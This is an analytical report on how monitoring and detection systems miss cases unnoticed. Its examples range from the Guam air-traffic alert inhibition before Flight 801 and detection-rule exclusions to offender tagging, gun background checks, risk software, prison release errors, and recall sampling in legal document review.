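| March 1993 | Technicians develop software that blocks alerts within 54 nautical miles, as a temporary way to reduce false warnings |
| February 1995 | The software goes into use |
| July 1995 | An FAA evaluation notes the inhibition for information only, so nobody has to act on it |
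| April 1996 | A new version of the software keeps the inhibition |
| April 1997 | Another evaluation does not mention that the system is still inhibited |
| 6 August 1997 | Flight 801 crashes |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the full system |

So for about two and a half years, the system could give warnings only in a ring one mile wide. The ring made up less than 4% of the original area, and none of it was near the airport. The FAA could not tell investigators the specific reasons for the change. False warnings were a real problem, though, and controllers still received about 18 a day after technicians had adjusted the restored system to reduce them.

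The NTSB concluded that the crash happened mainly because the captain had prepared and flown the approach badly and the other two crew members had not monitored him effectively. But it also criticised the FAA in its conclusions, which the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces. The system as first intended would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB judged this long enough for the approach controller to tell the tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill. It called the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate. In a letter about the accident, the NTSB named the deliberate inhibition of the system and the failure to manage it adequately as contributing factors.

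Even with enough time, the crew might not have acted on a warning from the tower. The captain had not reacted properly to the aircraft's own ground warning system or to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. A tower warning might have worked better because it would have come earlier and from outside the cockpit.

There is little evidence that anyone relied on the missing warning. The approach controller was still responsible for watching the flight on radar after handing it to the tower, but he told investigators that other duties might have kept him from doing so. The FAA had recorded the inhibition in 1995, so at least some of its staff knew about the gap. The 1997 evaluators may have assumed the system was working normally, or may never have considered it.

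### Why exclusions accumulate

Guam's inhibition was a temporary exclusion that nobody removed. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) measured how often this happens in SigmaHQ, a collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. One rule was meant to detect attackers disabling security tasks on Windows, but it also raised an alert whenever Microsoft Defender was upgraded. A maintainer changed the rule to exclude changes made by machine accounts.

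The study covers nine years and 8,234 revisions. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or about once for every 5.4 additions. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, allowing for those too recent to have a full history. Among rules whose exclusions had ever changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began.

These counts are approximate because the authors used a program to identify exclusions. When they checked it against hand labelling, about one in six of the changes it flagged was not a true exclusion, and it missed about 9% of the real ones.

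Some exclusions are hard to see even in a careful review. A maintainer added one more program to the trusted list in a rule designed to catch password theft. The number of conditions in the rule stayed the same, as did the "last changed" date written in the file. The authors calculate that a method that compares only the structure of rules would miss 31% of the narrowing.

Their explanation is that someone dealing with a flood of false alarms has a reason to add an exclusion, whereas removing one is "nobody's" task. Adding an exclusion can take a single line, but before removing it, a maintainer has to find out what it was for, whether the original problem still exists, and whether anything else now depends on it.

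The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit if most old exclusions in the collection were still justified, since Defender, for example, still needs upgrades. A better test is whether maintainers remove exclusions sooner when the rule is the only one in the collection that covers a particular method of attack. We would expect this if maintainers reviewed exclusions by importance, but the authors found no significant difference, although their result doesn't rule out a small one.

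The study covers a public collection, and organisations may add or remove exclusions in the versions they run. It also can't show how many attacks the exclusions concealed. But of the exclusions based on a file's location, an attacker without special privileges could meet 64% by choosing the right filename. An organisation with too many exclusions to review at once could start with those, especially the ones that apply most widely.

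### Following a test case from input to response

A seeded test can find faults in a monitor that appears to be running normally. Staff put a case that the monitor should catch into the live stream and check whether an alert arrives. A single failed test is enough to reveal a fault, and with many such cases an organisation can also estimate its miss rate.

A test case has to enter the system at the same point as real cases. On a heart monitor, that means taking a lead off a volunteer or a simulator, because a test signal sent straight to the alarm would set it off whether or not the leads were attached. At Guam, a simulated aircraft flying too low could have triggered a warning in the one-mile ring but would not have done so near the airport.

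Test cases can also go out of date. Wright discovered the amiodarone fault when the reminder did not appear for several test patients. A permanent test patient created before November 2009 would have had the old code, so the reminder would still have appeared for that patient. Testers should therefore create a new case for each test, entering it the way staff enter real ones.

The test should continue until the right person responds. Flight 801's crew had already switched to the tower's radio frequency, so the approach controller could no longer speak to them directly. After an alert appeared on his screen, he would have had to call the tower, and the tower would have had to call the crew, all within 64 seconds. A test that ended with the alert on his screen would have left out both calls. He was also covering three positions alone while a colleague was on a break, and a test at a quieter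 time would not have reproduced that workload. A hospital would likewise learn more by testing at night or during a handover. After someone acknowledges the alert, the tester should leave the lead off to see whether the alarm returns or anyone comes.

Some of the healthcare organisations in the 68-case study had a policy against testing in the live system. Such testing is risky because staff might act on a fictional patient or leave a real one to do so. But several reminders had worked in the test system and failed in the live one because the two had different settings. An organisation can reduce the risk of live testing by choosing a test that requires no treatment, telling one supervisor in advance, and removing the case as soon as someone responds.

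How often to repeat the test depends on how long the organisation can tolerate a fault. A weekly test that reliably detects a fault limits it to about a week. That would have been short enough for the thyroid reminder, but it is far too long for a patient on a heart monitor. The bedside monitor therefore needs a continuous check on its own leads, plus an occasional test to confirm that alerts from this check still bring someone to the patient.

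## Assumed coverage in criminal justice

Courts, police and prisons use automated systems to judge people they cannot watch in person. A prisoner may go home early because he will wear an electronic tag, a gun sale may go ahead because a records search found nothing, and police may visit a woman less often because software rated her risk as low. In several well-known cases where someone was then killed, records show that nobody answered alerts or that officials had known about a gap for years. News reports of such deaths tend instead to blame officials for trusting the system.

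### What an electronic tag reports

The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the tags that people wear in England and Wales, usually on the ankle. Some use radio signals to show whether the wearer is at home during a curfew. Others also record location by GPS, and a third kind measures alcohol in sweat. None of them shows what the wearer is doing, so if he attacks someone at home during his curfew, the tag still shows that he is complying.

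A GPS tag also depends on zones that an officer draws on a map, marking places the wearer must avoid or must not leave. Software compares the wearer's position with these zones to detect a breach. Without them, the system still collects his position but has nothing to compare it with.

Different organisations handle the alerts in different places. In England and Wales, a private company, Serco, runs a 24-hour monitoring centre and passes possible breaches to the police, the probation service or the Home Office, depending on why the person is tagged. In Massachusetts, the probation service runs its own monitoring programme, and handling alerts is one of the programme's core functions, according to the state audit *Office of the Commissioner of Probation*. In California, the alerts discussed below went to parole agents, who also had to visit parolees and do the rest of their casework.

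### California: a tag with no zones

Phillip Garrido abducted 11-year-old Jaycee Dugard in California in 1991 and held her captive for 18 years. He was on parole for much of that time, and towards the end he wore a GPS tag. In 2009, the state's inspector general found that parole agents had ignored 335 alerts about the tag losing its signal, according to ABC News' *California Official Admits Failure in Jaycee Dugard Case*. Matthew Cate, who ran the corrections department, blamed the location of Garrido's house and poor reception. The agent had only about 45 minutes a week for each case.

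The alerts from Garrido's GPS tag arrived and nobody acted on them, which is a different failure from a monitoring system missing a case. If most of the alerts came from poor reception, the agents had some reason to discount them. Even a perfect signal would not have revealed the crime, because it would have shown Garrido at home, where he was keeping Dugard. The case shows poor supervision and a limit of GPS tags, but it does not show that anyone dropped a check because they expected the tag to expose a captive.

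A second California case is much closer to assumed coverage. The California Office of the Inspector General's *The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Supervision of John Gardner* (2010) concerns a sex offender who wore a GPS tag for 13 months, until his parole ended in September 2008. He murdered a 14-year-old girl in February 2009 and a 17-year-old in February 2010.

A risk test had not rated Gardner as high-risk, so the department put him in its "passive" programme, in which alerts usually reached the agent the next day. The company that supplied the system trained the agents and told them that they did not need to review a passive parolee's movements unless the system alerted them to a violation. But the department did not require agents to set up zones to enforce curfews, and it used none for Gardner, so the system could not produce the alerts about his movements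 that his agent was relying on.

The inspector general obtained the stored GPS data and compared it with Gardner's parole conditions. Gardner had broken his curfew 158 times, counting only occasions when he was more than a quarter of a mile from home. He had repeatedly visited a storage unit, which his parole conditions prohibited, and housing that overlooked a preschool playground. One morning in July 2008 he drove twice into the visitors' car park of a prison and stayed for about three minutes in all. In California, it is a felony for someone who has served a prison sentence to enter prison grounds without permission. Gardner told investigators that he had been giving a lift to a friend who wanted to visit an inmate.

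The monitoring system certainly had a gap, and the training instruction shows that the department relied on the absence of alerts. The evidence that it believed an alert would follow any serious breach is less direct. The instruction is consistent with that belief, but the department may instead have decided that lower-risk parolees did not justify the time. In January 2009, its secretary announced that it was keeping a commitment to fit every sex offender on parole with a GPS device and "monitor them aggressively", although agents still did not have to look at the movements of parolees on passive monitoring. He may have believed that the tags amounted to aggressive monitoring, or he may have been reassuring the public.

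How much harm the gap caused is harder to establish. The district attorney told the inspector general that she would have charged Gardner over the prison visit under California's three-strikes law, with a possible sentence of 25 years to life. But she said this after the murders, and a prosecutor in 2008 might have been more lenient about a three-minute stop in a car park. One of the lesser sentences the inspector general considered would have kept him in prison for 18 months. If it had started on the day of the visit, it would have ended in January 2010, about six weeks before the second murder.

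In March 2010 the department began requiring agents to review some of the data for passive parolees, but only 13% of it. The inspector general thought that this would probably still have missed the prison visit and many of the parole violations. That is reasonable for the visit, which took a few minutes on one day. But there were 158 curfew breaches in 13 months, or about one every two and a half nights. An agent who checked a dozen nights at random would very probably have found at least one, and could then have checked the rest.

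The inspector general recommended that trained analysts review all the data in batches, and that zones be set up automatically for conditions that apply to large groups of parolees.

### Tennessee: alarms that officers did not confirm

Tennessee's automatic zones around schools, parks and day-care centres produced more alarms than the state's officers dealt with. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Board of Probation and Parole* (2012) examined every alarm from 68 tagged offenders between March and December 2011.

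| Reason for the alarm | Alarms | Cleared or confirmed by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Tag was on its charger | 27,129 | 16.3% |
| Wearer entered a preloaded area, such as a school or park | 5,232 | 18.7% |
| Wearer left an area where he had to stay | 830 | 16.3% |
| Tag failed to call in | 635 | 27.1% |
| Wearer entered another prohibited area | 221 | 6.3% |
| Strap might have been tampered with | 31 | 83.9% |
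| All alarms, including other kinds | 38,476 | 18.1% |

The overall figure of 18% covers all kinds of alarm, not just zone alarms, and about seven in ten of the alarms indicated only that someone was charging his tag. The auditors therefore looked separately at six kinds of alarm that required action, and found that officers had cleared or confirmed 19% of those alarms.

Officers may have read some of the alarms they did not confirm. They also received emails about some alarms, and an officer who decided that an alarm was harmless might not have bothered to confirm it. The board had not finalised its instructions on what officers should do. Three quarters of the alarms for preloaded areas lasted no more than five minutes, and the wearer could often have been driving past a school. But 85 alarms for other prohibited areas lasted more than five minutes, and officers confirmed none of them.

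Officers had asked for a button that would confirm all their alarms at once. The board refused, on the advice of the system's supplier, because officers might skim the list and overlook something important. This kept the confirmation meaningful but left officers with thousands of trivial alarms. As with the school's weapon scanner, catching more cases had created more work for the people responding. California's inspector general had anticipated this problem and recommended ranking zone alarms by importance and sending the less urgent ones to analysts.

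Coverage may have been high in Tennessee, since the alarms did reach officers, but the response to them was poor. The Texas State Auditor's *The Department of Criminal Justice's and Board of Pardons and Paroles' Processes* (2023) later found a similar failure in a department that did not investigate all its tag alerts.

One of the Tennessee results could reflect reliance on the tags. In 2011, only 8 of 70 files on GPS-monitored offenders met all the board's supervision requirements, compared with 69 of 120 files on other offenders. Officers may have put less effort into visits and other checks because they trusted the tags. However, tagged offenders may also have had more supervision requirements, which would make a file less likely to meet them all. To distinguish between these explanations, the auditors would have had to compare the same requirement, such as a monthly home visit, across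 both groups.

The auditors also compared the board's list of offenders with death records and found 82 people still listed as under active supervision after they had died. One had been dead for more than 19 years. In two cases, officers had entered information implying that the offender was still alive. The 82 were a small share of more than 60,000 offenders, but they mean that an entry in the supervision record did not prove that an officer had seen the offender.

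### England and Wales: people ordered to wear a tag

Electronic tagging can't monitor people who haven't been fitted with a tag. In March 2026, HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which oversees tagging in England and Wales, recorded about 28,700 people as tagged. It was also reviewing about 8,900 cases in which a person had an active tagging order but no tag, about 24% of everyone ordered to wear one.

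The true number of unmonitored people could be lower than 8,900, because some of these orders had ended and staff had left them active by mistake. It could also be higher, because the figure leaves out people whose tags had been disconnected for 14 days or more, some of whom were still in the total of 28,700 recorded as tagged. The Spectator Australia attributes an estimate of around 5,450 unmonitored people to the Ministry of Justice. It adds that some may be back in prison, while others may have refused a tag, gone missing or still be waiting for a visit. HMPPS would need to separate these groups, because a person in prison poses no immediate risk to the public but a missing person might.

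Serco's performance target for fitting tags, which requires two attempts within the set time in 95% of cases, could easily give a manager the wrong impression. Serco met the target in February 2026, but only 62% of the people it visited had a tag after those two attempts. Serco was not always to blame, because some people had been out when it called and others had refused. For much of the changeover from the previous contractor, which began in 2024, HMPPS formally judged Serco on four measures, none of which covered timely attempts to fit tags, though it tracked other measures informally. *Electronic monitoring statistics publication England and Wales March 2026* (2026) explains that the government paused the official figures for part of this period, which left the public with less information.

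Delays can also make an alert much less useful. Serco sends an initial notification after a breach, but in most cases its contract gives it between 29 and 53 hours from the breach to provide the details. The National Audit Office found that some people working in the system expected police or probation officers to act immediately. They overestimated the system's speed, which is a slightly different mistake from overestimating how many breaches it catches. No one knows how many breaches lead to enforcement, because the agencies don't collect the data.

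The government is nonetheless expanding tagging. Under a scheme due to start in September 2026, prisoners were to leave prison earlier on the presumption that they would then wear a tag. The Ministry of Justice had estimated that up to 22,000 more people a year would need one. The expansion clearly shows the government relying on tags, since they partly replace time in prison. But senior officials must have known that the system had a gap when they expanded it, though they did not know how large the gap was, because HMPPS was already reviewing the 8,900 cases and had recognised that the service was operating outside its own limits on risk.

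HMPPS expected its tagging programme to give those who pass sentence more confidence. A judge who grants bail on condition that the defendant wears a tag may assume that someone will fit it within a day or two. There is no published evidence on what judges assume, so asking them would be a useful next step.

### Spain: bracelet records that courts could not obtain

Courts in Spain can order a man to wear a bracelet that raises an alert if he comes too close to a woman he has abused. In 2024 the contract for the service passed from Telefónica to a joint venture of Vodafone and Securitas. In its annual report, published in September 2025, the State Prosecutor's Office said that for months after the changeover, courts could not obtain data from before it. The office said this had led to a large number of provisional dismissals and acquittals of men accused of breaching restraining orders.

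The Ministry of Equality, which is responsible for the service, replied that the bracelets had kept working and the women had remained protected. It said the problem had been a delay in accessing older data, which had since been resolved.

The prosecutors' and the ministry's accounts could both be true. If a man approached a woman in early 2024, the bracelet could have raised an alert and brought the police, and the court could still have lacked the record it needed a few months later. The missing record would not mean that the bracelet had missed the approach. The prosecutors' complaint is about evidence of past breaches and the ministry's reply is about live protection, so neither shows how often the bracelets failed to raise an alert. The lost access makes that harder to find out, since investigators would need the old location data to look for approaches that set off no alarm.

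The dispute does not establish assumed coverage, which would require evidence that officials skipped a test transfer because they believed the data had transferred properly. An organisation that changes its contractor could test the transfer by requesting some old records through the new system before the previous one shuts down.

### Gun purchases: when no record means yes

In the United States, a licensed gun dealer must normally request a background check before selling to a member of the public. The FBI or, in some states, a state agency searches databases for criminal convictions, court orders and other reasons why the buyer cannot legally own a gun. If it finds nothing that bars the buyer, it tells the dealer to proceed.

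The check is therefore designed to pass buyers when it finds no disqualifying record, so it cannot distinguish a buyer with no convictions from one whose conviction nobody reported. A sale can also go ahead before the check is finished. If the FBI finds a possible match and needs to investigate, it tells the dealer to wait, but for most buyers federal law lets the dealer complete the sale after three business days without an answer.

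Devin Kelley passed FBI background checks to buy guns after leaving the US Air Force. In 2012 a court-martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and her young son, which barred him from buying a gun. The Air Force never sent his fingerprints or the outcome of his case to the FBI. On 5 November 2017 he killed 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 2018 that the Air Force had missed four opportunities to submit the fingerprints and two to submit the outcome, and had no valid reason for either failure.

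Kelley's case was one of many. The inspector general's *Evaluation of Fingerprint Card and Final Disposition Report Submissions by Military Service Law Enforcement Organizations* (2017) compared the armed forces' own lists of convictions in 2015 and 2016 with what the FBI had received. Of 2,502 convictions that required a report, the FBI had no fingerprints for 601 (24%) and no record of the outcome for 780 (31%). The Air Force did better than the other services, with 14% of fingerprints and 14% of outcomes missing.

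The records clearly had a gap, and sales went ahead because the search found nothing. But the evidence does not show that the responsible officials believed the records were complete. The same inspector general's office had reported in 1997 that the Army and Navy were failing to send the FBI fingerprints in more than 80% of the cases it examined, and it found large gaps again in 2015. The dealers did not need any opinion about military records, because the law specified what they should do when the FBI raised no objection. A rule can make an organisation act as though coverage were complete even if nobody involved would say that it was.

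Better records might not have stopped Kelley from getting a gun. He could have bought one from a private seller, and the background check system would not have covered the sale because federal law does not require private sellers to run checks. A federal judge still ruled in 2021 that the government was 60% responsible for the harm, and the government later settled with survivors and families.

Congress responded to the shooting with a 2018 law that requires federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they are submitting their records. This makes someone answerable for missing records, provided that each agency counts convictions from the courts' own lists rather than from the reports it has sent.

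### VioGén: women whom the software rated as low risk

Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. A police officer answers questions about the man, the woman and the violence she has reported. The software then produces a rating, which helps determine how often the police contact the woman and what other protection she gets. Until 2025 the possible ratings were "not appreciated" (meaning negligible), low, medium, high and extreme.

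Officers can raise the software's rating if they think it is too low, but they seldom do. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in a New York Times investigation, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (2024), that police accepted the rating about 95% of the time. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gave the same figure in 2022. Officers may be deferring to the software, or they may be considering its ratings and usually agreeing with them. To find out, researchers would have to ask officers for their own rating before showing them the software's.

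The New York Times also reported that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whose cases VioGén had assessed since 2007. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, 55 of the women, or 56%, had a negligible or low rating. Many more women have low ratings than high ones, so that share alone doesn't show that the ratings were worse than useless. Suppose 100,000 women report violence, 85,000 of them get one of the two lowest ratings, and 30 are later killed, with about the same split of ratings as in the review.

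| Rating | Women | Killed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 85,000 | 17 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Medium or above | 15,000 | 13 | About 1 in 1,150 |

A woman in the higher-rated group would be more than four times as likely to be killed, so the rating would be informative. Most of the killings would still be in the group that the police had protected least. Moving all 85,000 women to a higher level might save some of them, but it would spread the same number of officers over many more cases.

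VioGén's designers built the rating mainly to predict further violence of any kind, although people also want it to predict killings. They added a separate scale for that risk only later. A man who is unlikely to hit his partner again may be one of the few who would kill her. Most women killed by partners in Spain had never reported those partners to the police, so VioGén could not assess their cases.

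Defenders of the system say that more women would die without it. Officials told the New York Times that repeat attacks had fallen to about 15% of cases, from about 40% without the system. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed were later killed. The fall in repeat attacks is encouraging, but the software may not have caused all of it, because police training, shelters and the law also changed over those years. Women may also have become less willing to report a second attack. The rarity of killings does not show that the low ratings were right, since killings would be rare among women rated low risk even if the system gave everyone that rating.

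One case comes closer than the statistics to meeting the test for assumed coverage. The New York Times describes a woman who reported her husband in 2016 and received a negligible rating. The next day she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her. In 2020 a Spanish court ordered the state to compensate her family for failing to protect her. Unusually, both the judge's belief and the judge's conduct are on record. But the judge might have refused even without the rating, given the husband's lack of a criminal record.

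The version of VioGén that the ministry introduced in January 2025 no longer has the "not appreciated" level, so every open case now has at least a low rating. This should stop anyone from taking a rating to mean there is no danger. It may also give some basic protection to women who would previously have had very little. But renaming the bottom level does not make the software better at identifying a man who is about to kill, and a judge could still treat "low" as a reason to refuse an order.

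### Prison releases: paper, people and missing records

On 24 October 2025, Chelmsford prison mistakenly freed Hadush Kebatu, who was serving a sentence for sexual offences, including one against a 14-year-old girl. Staff should have handed him over for transfer to an immigration removal centre. The government asked Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, to investigate his case and then others. *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) reports that the prison's reception area had the minimum number of officers on the morning of 24 October, but its only supervising officer was available for just 75 minutes.

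Kebatu was one of 179 people recorded as released in error from prisons in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, down from 262 the year before. The review groups the causes of such mistakes into four types, which differ in how far they involve treating the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

| Type of error | Example | Does it involve reliance on silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence miscalculation | Staff work out the wrong release date | No, they may have all the information |
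| Missed information | A warrant never arrives, or nobody reads the email | Yes, if staff take the lack of a warrant to mean that they can release the prisoner |
| Incorrect outcome | A record says bail when the court ordered custody | No, staff believe a wrong record |
| Mistaken identity | Staff overlook an alias | Yes, if they search one name and take the lack of a match as reassurance |

Even the errors that occur because a document never arrived are mostly due to problems with paperwork, email and overworked staff. A clerk who never receives a warrant may be relying on the courts to send it, but not on an automated monitor to detect that it is missing. On some of the forms they filled in after an error, prisons mentioned a staff shortage or an unusual number of releases in one day, but Owens did not think the forms contained enough evidence to judge how much staffing contributed.

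Prisons often learn of a mistaken release only when the person returns to custody or has some other contact with the criminal justice system, so the recorded number is a minimum. Owens found that this was apparently well known in the Ministry of Justice and HMPPS, yet the government had been giving the figure to Parliament as fact. Nobody regularly checked past releases for undetected errors, which may have kept the recorded number low. She saw no evidence that anyone had explicitly decided not to check, and suspected that the low number had helped to make the matter seem unimportant.

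After she raised this, officials examined 386 releases in which nobody had previously found an error. They found two people released too early, by two days and five days, and 14 held too long, in one case by 12 days. Officials concluded that there was no "large-scale issue" of undetected errors and that the overall error rate was probably below 1%.

Owens disagreed. Two errors in 386 cases is about 0.5%, roughly three times the known rate of 0.17%, so undetected errors could outnumber the recorded ones. The sample was also too small to support firm conclusions, and officials had not made certain that it included enough complicated sentences, where errors are more likely. It had originally included four errors that officials already knew about, and they replaced these with other cases. The Office for National Statistics calculated that a random sample of that size had only about a 0.4% chance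 of containing four known errors.

In this case, there is written evidence that people assumed the count was complete. The number of mistakes it missed is uncertain, and that assumption may be why a check was missing. The count depends on staff noticing and reporting mistakes rather than on an automated monitor, though the new checks could provide one.

### Counting the errors that the new checks prevent

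The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error* (2026), the government's response to the review, describes several new digital tools. Since March 2026, hourly checks in the Crown Court have flagged every case where a defendant's custody status has changed. Other software extracts information from documents, links one person's records when they are under several names, and redirects emails sent to the wrong prison. A calculator already works out release dates for 98.5% of sentence types. The ministry is also adding human checks for now, by paying for 90 more Crown Court clerks and 75 more administrative staff in magistrates' courts.

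According to the ministry, the hourly checks prevented ten releases in error between 13 March and 13 April. If all ten people would otherwise have been released, that is a substantial benefit, since prisons had been recording about 15 errors a month. But the share of errors the checks caught depends on how many they missed. If 11 such errors were about to happen in the Crown Court that month, the checks caught 91% of them, and if there were 40, they caught 25%. Some of the ten might also have been discovered without the hourly checks, for example when a prison queried a warrant.

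The fall from 262 recorded errors to 179 is little evidence of whether the hourly checks work, because they started less than three weeks before the end of the later year. The number would probably have fallen anyway, because a scheme to relieve overcrowding led prisons to release dozens of people by mistake in September 2024, which raised the earlier year's total. Prisons have also not yet discovered some of the later year's errors, and the ministry warns that recent figures may rise for this reason. A fairer comparison would use the number of errors that prisons had discovered by the same point after the end of each year.

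The official definition makes the effect of the Crown Court checks even harder to see. If a court clerk records the wrong outcome and the prison correctly follows that record, the statistics do not count the release as an error. They also exclude anyone who should have gone to prison but never arrived. These exclusions make sense for judging prisons' performance, but a member of the public would want the system to catch these cases too, and a check on court records is well placed to do so. The hourly checks could therefore prevent or miss many mistaken releases without changing the official figure.

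The calculator's 98.5% is the share of sentence types that the software can handle, not the share of prisoners or of correct dates. Staff must still work out the remaining 1.5% by hand, and these may include some of the most complicated sentences. Even for the types it covers, the calculator depends on receiving the right court record. If a second sentence is missing from the record, it will correctly calculate the date for the wrong sentence, and staff may be less inclined to question the result than a colleague's arithmetic.

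## Estimating how many cases are missed

To work out what share of mistaken releases the Crown Court's hourly checks catch, someone would have to estimate how many they miss. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, made this kind of estimate for two lawyers searching a database of evidence. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question, but on average they had found about 20%.

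### What the lawyers' searches missed

The database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a lawsuit. Blair (1996) later explained in *STAIRS Redux* that San Francisco was suing the contractors who had built its BART rail system, with $237 million at stake. The lawyers used IBM's STAIRS, which found documents containing the words they typed. Although STAIRS was a search tool rather than a monitor, the lawyers were in much the same position as people with a monitor, because they saw only the documents it found.

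The lawyers made 51 requests for information. Paralegals turned each request into searches and sent the results to the lawyer, who graded every document and could ask for more searching as often as necessary. A request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search was satisfactory, which meant the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had chosen this figure as the minimum they needed to defend the case.

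To measure the true share, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be very large. Instead, they sampled the parts where missed documents were most likely to be. If a search had required four words, for example, they looked at documents that contained some but not all of them. These documents fall into 14 separate groups, one for each possible combination of words. The lawyers graded random samples from these groups without knowing that the documents had not come from their own searches.

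Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their method. Recall ranged from 3% to 79% and averaged 20%. Apart from sampling error, this average is a maximum, because any missed documents outside the groups they sampled would make the true figures lower.

Of the documents the lawyers received, 79% were relevant, which probably made the system look good. But the lawyers could not see how many different ways people had written about the same thing. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for that word, but people who might have been to blame tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

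This is one of the few cases with evidence for all three parts of assumed coverage. The lawyers put their belief in writing, the researchers measured the gap, and the lawyers stopped searching because they thought they had found enough. However, the lawsuit had settled just before the study, so these searches did not affect its outcome. According to Blair, the city had settled partly because the company convinced it that the defence had better control of the evidence. IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

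Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, was the main critic. He did not dispute the 20% recall figure, but argued that it was typical of working systems when most of the results are relevant, and that users could find more if they accepted more irrelevant results. His example was Medlars, a medical literature service whose staff indexed articles by hand. Its narrow searches had a recall of 19%. Broad searches reached 89%, but four out of five documents they returned were irrelevant. Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it.

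The second objection is fair. The first is less damaging, because Salton attributed Medlars' manageable results to the variety of its collection, which covered all of biomedicine, whereas the lawyers' documents all concerned one lawsuit, and a search for a single common word could return more than 10,000 of them. Also, if 20% was normal, other lawyers using similar systems may have been just as wrong about how much they had found.

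### How courts check document searches

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that answer the other side's requests, sometimes from a collection of millions. Many lawyers now use software that learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the unread documents by likely relevance. Reviewers read from the top of the list and stop when they are finding few relevant documents. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) traced courts' acceptance of computer-assisted review to 2012, but found no ruling that using generative AI for these decisions is reasonable.

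Lawyers often check a document review by sampling only the documents that nobody read. Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, points out in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that this sample cannot include relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly marked as irrelevant.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
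|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Lawyers who sampled only the unread documents would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes. They would divide 250,000 by 330,000 and report a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives a recall of 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

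The sample sizes come from a 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Under the order, a lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 documents without being told which group each came from. A recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but isn't enough to establish one. The parties must also consider what the missed documents contain, because one missed memo could affect the outcome more than a thousand missed near-copies of an email.

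A study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 found a large difference between the two kinds of check. A team of 24 people used ranking software to review 45,004 documents from an opioid manufacturer's archive. A sample of the documents that the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then judged 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, which put recall at 64%. The expert's sample contained 73 relevant documents, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. With so few, the 64% could easily be wrong by about 11 points either way, but it is still far from 100%.

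Judges have begun to require sampling from the whole document collection. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a lawsuit over insulin prices in which the judge ordered Express Scripts, a company that manages drug benefits, to do this. The judge also accepted a target of 70% recall or higher as reasonable at that stage. Lawyers still argue about this sampling method. In another case, the *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists it among the issues the two sides had not settled before a July 2026 hearing.

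For a monitoring team, the documents that reviewers wrongly marked as irrelevant correspond to alerts that staff wrongly dismissed. A team that samples only unflagged cases won't find these dismissed alerts.

Even the fuller check covers only the documents that went into the review. Lawyers often use search terms to narrow the collection first. According to the ACEDS article, if the search terms find 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, the lawyers have found only 35% of all the relevant documents.

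### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

Suppose a monitor leaves 100,000 items unflagged. Staff examine a random sample of 1,500 and find three relevant items. That is 0.2% of the sample, so about 200 of the 100,000 are probably misses. If the monitor correctly flagged 400 other items, its recall is 400 out of 600, or about 67%.

This estimate is based on only three relevant items, and another random sample of the same size could easily have contained one or six. The 95% interval, which is roughly the range of totals that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from 41 misses to 584. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 91%, so the organisation knows that its monitor misses some cases but not whether it misses a tenth of them or more than half.

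A larger sample narrows the interval only slowly. If staff examined 6,000 items and found 12 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 200 misses, with an interval of about 103 to 349. The estimated range for recall would narrow to between 53% and 80%. At two minutes an item, examining the larger sample would take 200 hours instead of 50.

Finding no relevant items is easy to misread as proof that there are none. If 0.2% of the unflagged items were relevant, a random sample of 1,500 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none:

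0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.05

So a clean sample of 1,500 is only just compatible with 200 misses among the 100,000. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When a sample of n items contains no relevant ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. With 400 correct flags, the organisation can claim only that recall is at least 67%, even though the sample contained no misses.

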